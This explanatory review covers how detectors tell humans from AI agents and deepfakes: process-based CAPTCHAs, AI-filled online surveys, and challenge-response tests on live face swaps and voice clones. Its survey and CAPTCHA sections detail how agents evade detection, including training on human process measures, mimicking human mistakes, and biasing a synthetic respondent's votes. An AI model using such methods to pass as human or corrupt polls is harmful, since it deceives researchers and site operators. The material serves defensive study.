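When machines give the same answers as people, a website can still look at how a visitor reached an answer. Many detection systems already record mouse movements, scrolling and typing rhythm, usually without the visitor noticing, and show a puzzle only to visitors who look suspicious. These records are process evidence, gathered within seconds.

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how much such evidence adds. Three of the four authors work for Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection. The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs per agent. The tasks included two photograph CAPTCHAs and standard psychology tests such as remembering a list of digits or choosing between decks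 of cards.

People and agents scored about the same on the CAPTCHAs but differed in the order of their clicks. The researchers measured how far each solver worked through the squares in sequence, how often they changed direction between rows and columns, and how many extra squares they selected. For each psychology task, the researchers used measures from the research literature, such as whether a player sticks with a deck of cards after winning.

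They then trained a classifier for each task to separate people from agents. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. On the 13 tasks where agents performed as well as people, the classifiers averaged 0.88 using the process measures and 0.55 using the results alone.

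This is a clear difference, but an AUC of 0.88 is not enough to guard a website. If the scores of people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that made both errors equally common would reject one person in five and accept one agent in five. Lowering false rejections to 1% would let in about three-quarters of the agents. Combining several tasks could improve on this but would take more of the visitor's time.

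In a second study, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that three common kinds of classifier, trained to sort visitors into humans and bots, labeled 30 to 39% of AI agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the classifiers identified every agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. The classifiers were detecting the automation software, which doesn't produce the stream of signals that a physical mouse does, rather than how the model reasoned.

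The perfect score may partly reflect what the two groups were doing, since the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents were filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and doing other web tasks. A clue that comes from one generation of software may also disappear with the next.

### Whether the differences will last

Roundtable argues that differences in how people and AI models solve a task will outlast differences in ability, because AI developers are making models more capable, not more human. One of its summaries states that "Scaling AI will only widen this gap". Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* cites as evidence that a small open model behaved more like people than the leading commercial models did.

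The paper found that the smallest model's behaviour was, on average, closer to people's than GPT-5's was. But a classifier judging whether each run was human accepted 7.6% of GPT-5's runs and 6.8% of the smallest model's. Among the five untrained open models, acceptance did not rise or fall steadily with size.

More importantly, we can learn little about models trained to pass from models trained for other purposes. To test such training directly, Rmus and colleagues compared untrained agents with three kinds of trained model, using three of the psychology tasks that they could present as text. The first, Centaur, had learned from over 10 million human choices in psychology experiments. The second had learned to copy individual people's choices in the task at hand, and the third had also learned to match the process measures. The researchers did not try simply telling agents to act like people,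 which had helped GPT-4.5 so much in written conversation. The table shows how often the classifier judged each to be human. The second column covers process measures that the training had left out, and the third covers a task that the model had not trained on.

| Model | Measures used in training | Other measures, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained commercial agents | 0–8% | not tested | not tested |
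| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not tested |
| Trained on human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on choices and process measures | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The first column gives results on the same measures for the agents and Centaur without that training. The largest model in the last row passed as human 90.5% of the time. Each task-specific model learned from recordings of about 50 people and was trained on a single graphics processor, so closing the gap took little time, data or computing power.

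The gap opened again when the test changed. A defender who keeps inventing new tasks, or keeps the measures secret, would have an advantage, and Roundtable states that the method is robust when the AI doesn't know how it will be evaluated. But keeping the measures secret gives up one of the original requirements for CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out tests that depend on secrets, because an attacker who learns the secret can pass without solving any hard problem. The measures are also hard to keep secret when attackers can learn from whether each attempt passes or fails.

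New tasks also make more work for the defender, who needs fresh human recordings to know what normal behaviour looks like in each one. The three tasks in the experiment had little in common, which makes imitation hardest. If websites settled on a few formats, as they did with distorted text and photograph grids, attackers could train on those. Today's agents do solve the tasks differently from humans, but the differences persist mainly because few people have had a reason to train them away.

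### Honest people who fail

The original definition requires only a share α of the population to pass, so it allows for some people to fail. Von Ahn and colleagues gave the example of a colour-blind person facing a colour-based puzzle. The puzzles that stop current agents add further requirements. Clicking an eye to within 15 pixels is harder with a tremor, and a blind visitor cannot see a shape that appears only through motion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden people with disabilities disproportionately. Their 98.8% pass rate comes from a small human study, and they had already discarded formats that people found difficult.

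The usual remedy is to offer an alternative. Devopedia, an online reference for developers, recommends audio puzzles for people with impaired sight. But if a website accepts either version, an attacker can choose the easier one, so the website is only as secure as that version.

Checking how someone solves a CAPTCHA may wrongly reject people who use assistive software. Someone who browses with a keyboard or a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, can press a button without moving a mouse. Choudhary and colleagues used missing mouse movement as one of the main signs of an agent, and their human data came entirely from recordings of people using a mouse. Rmus and colleagues note that their idea of human behaviour comes from one small group of online participants. Neither study measured false rejections among people who use assistive software. Unlike someone who fails a puzzle, who knows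 it and can ask for another, a person rejected for an unusual trace may never learn why.

### The price of a pass

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs reply that a puzzle doesn't have to be unbeatable to be useful. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its puzzles still work because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down, and adds that most visitors to its paying customers' sites never see one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, likewise describes the premise as economic rather than cryptographic. The few seconds of effort that annoy a single visitor become a serious expense for someone opening a million accounts.

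CAPTCHAs can reasonably be defended as a way to limit abuse, even when machines can solve them. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker pays *c/p* per pass on average, and will stop when a pass is worth less than that. A puzzle that machines solve slowly or expensively therefore still protects things of little value, such as a comment form.

Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs through commercial services. Wang and colleagues cite measurements showing that these workers solve 80 to 90% correctly on the first try, within a few seconds to a few tens of seconds, at a price of half a cent to two cents per puzzle. Some services now combine human workers with AI. Attackers have also used unwitting solvers by showing another website's puzzle to visitors who wanted to view pornography, though Devopedia notes doubts about whether that was economical.

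This is a relay, and no puzzle can prevent it, because any puzzle the hired worker couldn't solve would also stop honest visitors. The price of human labour therefore limits how expensive a puzzle can make an attack. A person was still cheaper when GPT-5 cost up to ten cents for an easy puzzle and Gemini 3 Flash cost almost fifty cents for a new one. A harder puzzle may raise the worker's price, but only by taking more time, which every honest visitor must also spend. Checking the trace can expose a program that enters the worker's answer, but not a worker who does the clicking.

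The reduction to a hard AI problem doesn't cover hired human solvers either. It implies that any program that passes the CAPTCHA has advanced AI, but a person can pass without advancing it.

At best, a correct answer is evidence that some person was available when the puzzle appeared. It doesn't show that this person owns the account, wrote the message that follows or will be there a minute later. It also doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, because one worker can solve puzzles for thousands of accounts. Networks such as Idena try to prevent this by having all their members solve puzzles at the same moment. A perfect CAPTCHA would have stopped the programs that voted in the Slashdot poll, but the students could still have voted repeatedly by hand.

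## Online surveys answered by AI

Websites use CAPTCHAs mostly to keep programs out. Survey researchers need more, because a poll on climate policy is worthless if a language model supplied the opinions, even if a real person clicked every button. They need a person to be present, to take part only once, and to give their own answers.

Online surveys are a poor setting for verifying human authorship through live interaction. Many respondents come from platforms such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay them a dollar or two per survey. They answer at home, unobserved and at their own pace, so there is no useful deadline. They also get much the same questions, so there is no unpredictable challenge. The usual safeguard is the attention check, a question that tells the reader to pick a particular answer. It catches people who click without reading, but a language model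 can pass it because it processes the full text of the question.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program to test these safeguards. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes its two layers. The first reads the survey page, transcribes any video and enters the answers, simulating reading pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The second, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers.

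Each run starts with a randomly drawn persona with an age, gender, race, education, income, party and home state. For every question, the program sends the model this persona and all the earlier questions and answers, which keeps the new answer consistent with them. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sporting events, because her children were grown. The average reported rent was $591 a month for personas in the lowest income bracket and $2,154 for those in the highest.

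Westwood took 20 attention checks from the research literature and ran each one 300 times, with a new persona each time. The tasks included following an instruction, showing an understanding of a passage, solving a logic puzzle and promising to pay attention. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in Roscoville, Alabama, which doesn't exist. Attackers may not need a commercial model. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) found that small, freely available models could pass the attention checks in a test survey.

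To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without using the first layer. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the model answers questions, and is little evidence of whether a survey platform would detect a program filling in the page. Westwood also ran the whole system on Qualtrics, a widely used survey tool, where it entered answers on pages that displayed a reCAPTCHA badge.

### Reverse shibboleths

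A reverse shibboleth question is one that a machine can answer and most people cannot. The name comes from the Bible, where soldiers identify their enemies by asking them to say "shibboleth", which the enemies cannot pronounce. An honest person says "I don't know" to a reverse shibboleth question, so a correct answer is a sign that a program is responding. Westwood's examples included solving an integral, quoting the US Constitution exactly and writing code in FORTRAN, an old programming language.

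The synthetic respondent declined 97.7% of these tasks, in wording that varied with the persona. It attempted the integral most often, in 11.7% of trials, and the few attempts came mainly from personas with postgraduate degrees. But Westwood had developed the prompt partly on questions of this kind, then finalized it before running the other experiments. The result therefore shows that a cheat who expects such questions can prepare for them, but not how an unprepared agent would do. The program also revealed its knowledge by naming 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, a rate Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

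These questions can also wrongly flag people, because some know the answer, guess it or look it up. In a test by Prolific, two such questions caught 47% of AI agents and wrongly flagged 31% of humans. Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, still favour checks that exploit the limits of human reasoning over checks that exploit the weaknesses of AI. A cheat could respond by telling the model which mistakes people usually make.

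### How few answers would flip a poll

If a candidate leads by one percentage point in a poll of 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people. Each fake answer for the opponent reduces it by one, so 17 would reverse it. Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead.

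One extra instruction can bias the program. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party, the personas' stated party affiliations barely changed, but the share choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%.

Getting those answers into a poll is harder. Suppose a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000. Each account has a 1.6% chance of selection, so an attacker would need about 1,060 accounts to expect 17 of them to be selected. This would be a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts that pass as separate people. Westwood accepts that attackers would need to create accounts and get them selected, and expects polls that recruit by postal address to be largely immune.

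In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that an agent that can complete a survey when given the link may not be able to remain undetected in a panel, where the platform tracks devices, identities and past behaviour. Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, but in the October 2025 draft of his paper, Westwood says he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

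### Prolific's test

Prolific ran its own experiment and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a survey that contained seven kinds of check. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and an agent that Prolific built to avoid detection each completed it 25 times. All five received the same prompt to behave like a human. The human participants were Prolific users with the highest approval ratings.

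| Check | Agents caught | Humans passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 85% |

The checks that did well on both measures mostly rely on how the respondent operates the page, which Westwood's 6,000 trials did not test. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found that ordinary survey questions are bad at catching AI, and Prolific found that behaviour and software traces can still catch it.

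| | Westwood | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One custom program, with some tasks repeated on other models | Four commercial agents and one custom agent |
| Checks | Questions and puzzles | Questions, illusions, mouse movements and software traces |
| Human comparison group | None | 124 or 125 people |
| Who ran the test | The agent's creator | The check's creator |
| Kept private | Scripts that submit the answers | The bot check |

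The lack of a comparison group weakens Westwood's study, as Gordon points out in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Without one, we can't tell which of the program's answers would look odd beside those of real people. Prolific's weakness is its choice of agents to test. Its custom agent was meant to resemble Westwood's, but it was the only one of the five to fail the attention checks at a significant rate, while Westwood's almost never failed them.

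Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to survey participants and offers the check to its customers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company funded the research, two of the authors are employees and a third is a past adviser. The other authors, who are academics, said the company had not paid them. Westwood declined to join the project, citing Prolific's financial stake, and noted that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not given them access to the check. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run his agent against the check.

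According to Retraction Watch, the check identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and misjudged none of the 124 completed by humans. (Gordon's own article gives 125 humans.) The 95% confidence interval for the false rejection rate runs from 0 to 2.9%, because at a true rate of 2.9% the chance of all 124 people passing would be 0.971¹²⁴, or about 2.5%. A survey of 1,000 honest people could therefore lose as many as 29. The rate may also be higher among people with less spotless records than these participants.

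The 125 detected surveys are weaker evidence than they appear because they came from only five agents, and the 25 runs of each agent are largely repetitions. If each agent is counted once, the check caught five out of five. Even if those five were a random sample of all possible agents, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 52% for the share of agents that escape detection.

CloudResearch, a rival platform, has announced a contest offering $50,000 to anyone whose agent gets past the detection systems it sells. A research team at MIT, rather than CloudResearch, will oversee the contest and publish the error rates. The contest will mix 500 agents with 500 verified humans. If the systems misjudged none of the humans, the upper limit on the false rejection rate would fall to about 0.7%.

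### How common AI answers are

Prolific's researchers then used the check on real panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The check flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. A rate of 1% is within the margin of error for false rejections, so the few respondents flagged elsewhere could all have been human. The flagged respondents were probably old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were poor, while three chatbots given the survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. An agent good enough to evade the check would not appear in these figures.

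*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates, using a different set of AI-detection tests. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent fails and human respondents online fail as often as the people tested in person, agents made up about 4% of respondents on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But people hurrying through paid surveys at home may fail more often than people in a laboratory, which would make these estimates too high.

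Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, traced most of the bad data on several platforms to fraudulent users outside the United States. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the team showed pictures of objects to MTurk users with a record of poor answers. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", 96% gave the Indian name. The team also invited suspected bots to video interviews, and people turned up. Some sellers on Facebook offered MTurk worker accounts.

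These respondents were human, but they misreported who they were, and a market in accounts also means that one person can take the same survey more than once. Leib Litman, a co-author, co-founded CloudResearch, so this team also has a commercial interest. Its studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before capable agents were widely available, so they don't show how many respondents use agents now.

Unusual timing is not enough to identify a bot either. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of patterns in response times. Chetverikov (2026) disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but they still consider such studies vulnerable.

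Survey participants who get help from AI appear to be more common than autonomous agents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 gave answers they had apparently not typed themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged four of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, mainly by checking whether participants copied the questions and pasted in outside text, and whether they admitted using AI.

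Higher figures often don't measure how many respondents use AI in a given survey. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific respondents reported using AI for open-ended questions at all. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that survey said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% used it very frequently. Copying and pasting alone doesn't reliably indicate AI use either. Xu and Malkin saw at least one such event in 30.7% of responses, including many that they did not suspect of AI use.

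### When a person submits a machine's answer

A bot check doesn't address cheating by a person who asks ChatGPT a survey question and pastes in the reply. Passing the check is evidence that a human is present, and this respondent is present, using an ordinary browser and mouse. Prolific has a separate check for AI-assisted text, which looks for signs such as pasting and switching tabs.

Respondents who retype a model's answer remove the most obvious sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that their method would miss them, but doubt that anyone would bother, since retyping saves no time. It could still be worthwhile for a respondent with weak English who needs to pass as an American. Multiple-choice questions require no retyping, because the respondent can ask a model which box to tick and the survey records a human click.

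The wording of the answers is also limited evidence. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots, and on AI versions of those answers. When a model had written the whole answer from the question alone, the best detector for each survey had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93. When the model had only polished a person's answer, the range fell to 0.64 to 0.74. Against agents imitating a particular respondent, the best detectors averaged 0.61, not far above chance. Analysing each respondent's answers together raised the average to 0.75, because the agents wrote answers of more uniform length and skipped fewer optional questions. Even then, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people would catch only 28% of the agents.

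The most common reason Prolific users in that survey gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. A survey still records a respondent's opinion if a model only tidies the wording, but not if the model supplies the opinion. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, and 30% of the answers they judged to be human included a request to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers covered more themes, with a median of four instead of one, but resembled each other more closely. A researcher who sees only the submitted text usually cannot tell whether a model corrected the respondent's grammar or supplied the opinion.

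## Checking a face or voice during a call

On a phone or video call, unlike in an online survey, a verifier can make an unexpected request and observe the response. The main threat is a real-time deepfake, in which software replaces an impostor's face or voice with someone else's while the impostor talks and moves normally. The impostor hears every request and can react to it. A living person is usually present whether or not the caller is an impostor, so the verifier has to work out whose face or voice it is.

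### How live face swaps and voice clones work

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes the steps a typical face swap repeats for every frame of video. One network finds the face, and another marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The software rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and a third network, the swapper, generates the target's face with the impostor's expression. The software then turns the new face back to the original angle, blends it over the impostor's and adjusts the skin colour. Finally, it sends the picture to a virtual camera, a program that video-call software treats as an ordinary webcam. The rest of the head and the background still come from the impostor's video.

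A video call looks live at about 15 frames a second, which gives face-swapping software an average of 67 milliseconds to produce each frame. DeepFaceLab, a well-known face-swapping program, produced only 1.2 frames a second on an eight-core processor, but 23.5 with the help of a gaming graphics card. Most swappers also generate each frame separately or use no more than ten earlier ones, so the new face can flicker when something moves quickly in front of it.

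A swapper also works best on poses and lighting like those in its training data. Mittal and colleagues trained four versions of one swapper on videos of a person looking left, right, up or down, and each version worked poorly on the other directions. A fifth version, trained on all four directions, handled them all. A well-chosen request puts the caller in conditions missing from the training data, or puts something in front of the face that the software treats as part of it.

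Voice converters separate a speaker's words from the sound of their voice, then recreate the words in the target's voice. Some need only one recorded sentence from the target. Converters learn mostly from clean recordings of ordinary speech, so whispering or background music can cause errors.

### Presentation and injection attacks

An attacker can fool a face check with a presentation attack or an injection attack. In a presentation attack, a real camera films something false, such as a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, a synthetic stream replaces the camera's output, typically through a virtual camera. A check that looks for mask edges or screen glare will find neither in an injected stream.

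The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test defences against presentation attacks. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that injection through a virtual camera falls outside its scope. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. A good result under the ISO standard is therefore little evidence that a product can stop a live face swap.

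Asking the caller to move does not close this gap, because a live swap copies the movements of the person behind it. If that person turns their head, the fake head turns too. Firc and colleagues cite studies in which injected streams got past commercial face checks, including some that vendors advertised as active tests. The verifier has to look for damage to the picture as well as check that the caller did what was asked.

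### Which requests damage a face swap

Mittal and colleagues sorted possible requests into four groups: moving the head or body, covering part of the face, deforming the face, and changing the light on it. They picked eight requests and filmed 47 people performing them and sitting naturally. They then used three programs to make each participant look like each of the others, which produced up to 2,162 fakes per program for each request. With 409 real videos, the total came to 56,247 clips.

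The table shows an automated score of how badly the fakes did, averaged over the three programs. A fake scored 100% if software could not find the requested action in it. Otherwise, the score measured how far its realism fell below that of a real video of the target doing the same thing.

| Request | Group | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 13% |
| Turn the head | Movement | 27% |
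| Shine a flash at the face | Light | 49% |
| Change expression | Deformation | 61% |
| Put on sunglasses | Covering | 68% |
| Stick out the tongue | Deformation | 82% |
| Put on a face mask | Covering | 83% |
| Press a finger into the face | Deformation | 83% |
| Cover the face with a hand | Covering | 91% |

Missing actions contributed three times as much to these scores as loss of realism. The two face-swapping programs reproduced a head turn about 98% of the time, but a hand over the face only 6 to 11%. They had no separate component for telling a face from an object in front of it, so they painted the target's face over the hand, which seemed to vanish. Pressing on a cheek worked because even several hundred landmarks record too little of the face's shape to capture a deep dent, so the generated face did not deform properly.

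People also noticed the damage. The researchers taught recruits to recognise common flaws, and the 43 who passed a test each rated 45 clips. The clips were real videos and fakes from the two face-swapping programs. The researchers left out the third program's fakes because they were too easy to spot. The viewers' ratings separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.89, and the best threshold gave 81% accuracy. Viewers also found covering the face the most revealing, followed by deforming it. Changes in light confused them and made them suspect some real people.

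The automated score had an AUC of 0.80, while two existing deepfake detectors scored 0.50 and 0.54 on the same kind of material. But the degradation figures in the table require a genuine video of the target performing the same action for comparison, which a verifier on a call would not have. The viewers' results are a better guide to practice, although they knew to expect fakes.

Covering the face worked much less well against a better-prepared impostor. Mittal and colleagues trained an improved version of DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied footage and added a component that separates the face from objects. The adapted program resisted several of the requests, especially those that covered the face. This training needs plenty of footage of the target, which is easiest to get for a celebrity or a willing accomplice. To counter it, the researchers made four requests in a row.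 By the fourth, degradation scores from both viewers and software were close to 90%, but the experiment covered only ten identities and one adapted program.

### Requests for a voice

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study for phone calls, *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people reading sentences normally and while performing up to 20 tasks, such as whispering, speaking in a high pitch or talking over music. They then used FreeVC, a voice converter, to turn these 18,600 recordings into 1.6 million fakes. Software scored each clip on whether it contained the task, how many of the words it preserved and how natural it sounded.

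The software could barely distinguish real voices from fake ones on ordinary speech, with an AUC of 0.56. Ten tasks proved useful and raised the average AUC to 0.89. The best were speaking over instrumental music (0.98), speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth (0.97), saying foreign words (0.97) and whispering (0.92).

Six tasks that had worked against the converter in Yasur and colleagues' 2023 study had already failed against FreeVC. One of them, speaking while clapping, scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

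The researchers then tested whether a classifier could help people. They chose a harder set of clips, half real and half fake, in which the impostor and target sounded alike and the recordings were clear. Each of 91 listeners gave a verdict, saw the classifier's, and could then change their mind. In a final comparison, the researchers let the classifier overrule the listener whenever it was more confident.

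| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Listener alone | 72.6% |
| Listener after seeing the classifier's verdict | 79.4% |
| Listener, unless the classifier was more confident | 84.5% |
| Classifier alone | 87.7% |

The classifier's advice turned 781 wrong answers into right ones and 216 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain of 565 out of 8,372 answers accounts for the rise of almost seven percentage points. Giving a reason for the classifier's verdict did not significantly change how often people accepted it.

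People using the classifier did better than people alone, but the classifier did best by itself. Mittal and colleagues want to keep a person in charge because software makes mistakes and nobody can recover a call after hanging up. This is a reasonable argument, but human control does reduce accuracy somewhat.

The tasks clearly helped unaided listeners, who were right 52% of the time on ordinary speech and 90% when the speaker talked over a song. It is less clear that the tasks helped the combined system, because when the classifier could overrule listeners, accuracy on ordinary speech was 88%, higher than on six of the ten chosen tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with the software's near-chance performance on ordinary speech in the full collection.

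Mittal and colleagues expect that some task will always defeat voice cloning, because the software doesn't simulate the physics of human speech. But a converter might learn to whisper without such a simulation if it were trained on enough whispered recordings, just as the improved face swapper learned to handle a hand. The researchers had not tested commercial cloning services such as ElevenLabs, and they acknowledge that the system needs different thresholds for people with speech impediments.

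### Newer face swaps

By 2026, face swapping took much less preparation. Anyone can download ready-made models of public figures to run in DeepFaceLive, and FaceFusion works from a few photographs. Firc and colleagues tested both by injecting their output through a virtual camera. Six people each recorded six sessions as themselves and twelve as an impostor, 108 in all. In each session, they held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions in random order.

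The researchers used a deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program. Its AUC was 0.88 while callers held still and averaged 0.99 over all the actions. The table lists the AUC for each type of action.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Change expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turn or lean | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |
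| Do two things at once | 0.93 | 0.87 |

No single type of action came close to 0.99, so much of the improvement may come from averaging over several stretches of video rather than from the actions themselves. Averaging makes any detector steadier. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to compare the actions with an equally long period of holding still.

Firc and colleagues found that FaceFusion was harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they held still, although covering the face was the most revealing request in *GOTCHA*. This was the only statistically significant difference from holding still, though they did not correct for making eight comparisons. The likely explanation is an optional FaceFusion component that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, but the researchers could not confirm this because they had it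 switched on in every FaceFusion test.

The complete system, which combined several signals and required callers to finish each action in time, accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 honest sessions. An 11% false rejection rate would be a serious problem for a bank, but the test had only six participants, so the true rate could be quite different.

Face swaps also slowed callers down. The system typically took 3.1 seconds to confirm an action in an honest session, 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. Average delay alone separated honest sessions from attacks with an AUC of 0.73. It separated them best when callers covered their faces, so timing could partly make up for the weaker visual evidence. But some of the delay came from generating and transmitting the fake, and a faster computer might reduce it.

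Another approach doesn't require the caller to do anything. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that tracks where each person looks during a two-person call. The software identified the output of two real-time generators with 82.5% accuracy. The researchers warn that it could mistake people with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, for deepfakes.

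### Changing the light or shaking the phone

In active probing, the verifier changes something around the caller and looks for the effect in the video. In *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment*, Shang and Wu (2020) used changes in the brightness of the caller's screen, which should brighten and dim a real face. But many webcams adjust their exposure automatically, which can hide the effect. In *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024) explain that a later method varied the colour of the light instead.

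A face swap might also pass such a test by accident. The screen lights the impostor's forehead and neck, and some programs match the colour of the generated face to the skin around it, so they could copy the change in light too.

Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, briefly displayed a simple shape on the screen and searched for its reflection in the caller's eyes. The face-swapping and animation programs of 2022 generated new eyes without the reflection, so the match with the shape was close to zero.

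The reflection is tiny, however. Guo and colleagues estimate its height in pixels as

*n* = *hrfM* / (*wd*(*d* − *f*)),

where *h* is the height of the shape, *r* the radius of the eye, *d* the distance to the screen, *f* the camera's focal length, *w* the height of its sensor and *M* the number of pixels in a vertical line. With a 14.5 cm shape, an ordinary 720-line webcam and a caller 30 cm from the screen, the reflection is about 16 pixels high. At 60 cm, the same formula gives only four pixels, too few to show much of a shape.

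The test recordings came from just two people sitting about 30 cm away, and the software needed four seconds to process each frame. An impostor who knew the shape in advance could draw it into the fake eyes. Guo and colleagues suggest using unpredictable patterns, such as text with the date and time, but the impostor's computer also receives the pattern and could add it live.

Choi and colleagues tried to avoid special patterns by using whatever was already on the shared screen. They trained a separate model for each of four people, using about 30 minutes of video per person. The models were 70% accurate at detecting whether the light on the face matched the shared content, compared with 58% for always answering yes. The researchers simulated deepfakes by pairing real faces with the wrong screen content, so they did not test an actual face swap. A bright lamp near the face defeats the method,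 and software that changes the lighting in a video can weaken it.

A phone's vibration motor can also serve as a probe. In *Shaking the Fake*, Xie and Luo (2024) made the caller's phone vibrate in a chosen pattern. The vibration slightly blurs the real parts of the picture, while a generated face can stay sharp. The method was over 95% accurate in tests with 15 people and five face-swapping programs. The caller must keep still for about four seconds, and the verifier's app must control the phone's motor and camera. An impostor who calls from a computer or alters the app can avoid the probe. *GOTCHA* and *PITCH* assume that the impostor controls their own equipment, which is a safer assumption when guarding against fraud.

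### Calling back

All these tests require either a person who suspects the call or a system that checks every caller. In August 2026, Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, described a 2025 fraud in Singapore. A company's chief financial officer joined a Zoom call in which every other participant, including the officer's boss, was AI-generated, and transferred roughly $500,000. The authorities later recovered the money. Fraunhofer mentions no attempt to test anyone on the call, and an employee who sees their boss on screen has little reason to ask the boss to cover their face.

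Many victims probably never issue a challenge because they already trust the caller. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted Tagging of Deepfake Audio Calls using Challenge-Response*, an earlier version of *PITCH*, argue that recognising a familiar voice quickly creates trust. If the voice sounds odd, the impostor can blame a cold or poor reception.

Fraunhofer is developing software that continuously monitors a call and warns participants when the call is probably a deepfake. Martin Steinebach, who leads the work, says participants must still check the caller's identity by asking specific questions or calling back on another channel. He also recommends using a second channel whenever someone suddenly asks for a bank transfer during a video call.

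Calling back lets an employee check a request without judging the video. The employee hangs up and calls the boss on a number from the company's own records, not one supplied during the call. If the boss never asked for the transfer, the fraud fails however convincing the fake was. To get past this check, an impostor would also have to take over the boss's phone line.

Passing a face or voice challenge shows at most that software isn't altering the caller's appearance or voice. A stranger using their own face would pass too, so the verifier still has to recognise the caller or compare them with an earlier record, as World's face matching does in meetings.

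Calling back works only when the verifier already has a trusted way to reach the person. A bank opening an account for a new customer may not have one. Calling back also fails when the person whose face appears on the call is part of the deception. For example, a job applicant might hire someone more skilled to do the interview using a copy of the applicant's face. When the employer calls back, the applicant can answer and say the interview was genuine.

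## Keystroke records as evidence of who wrote a text

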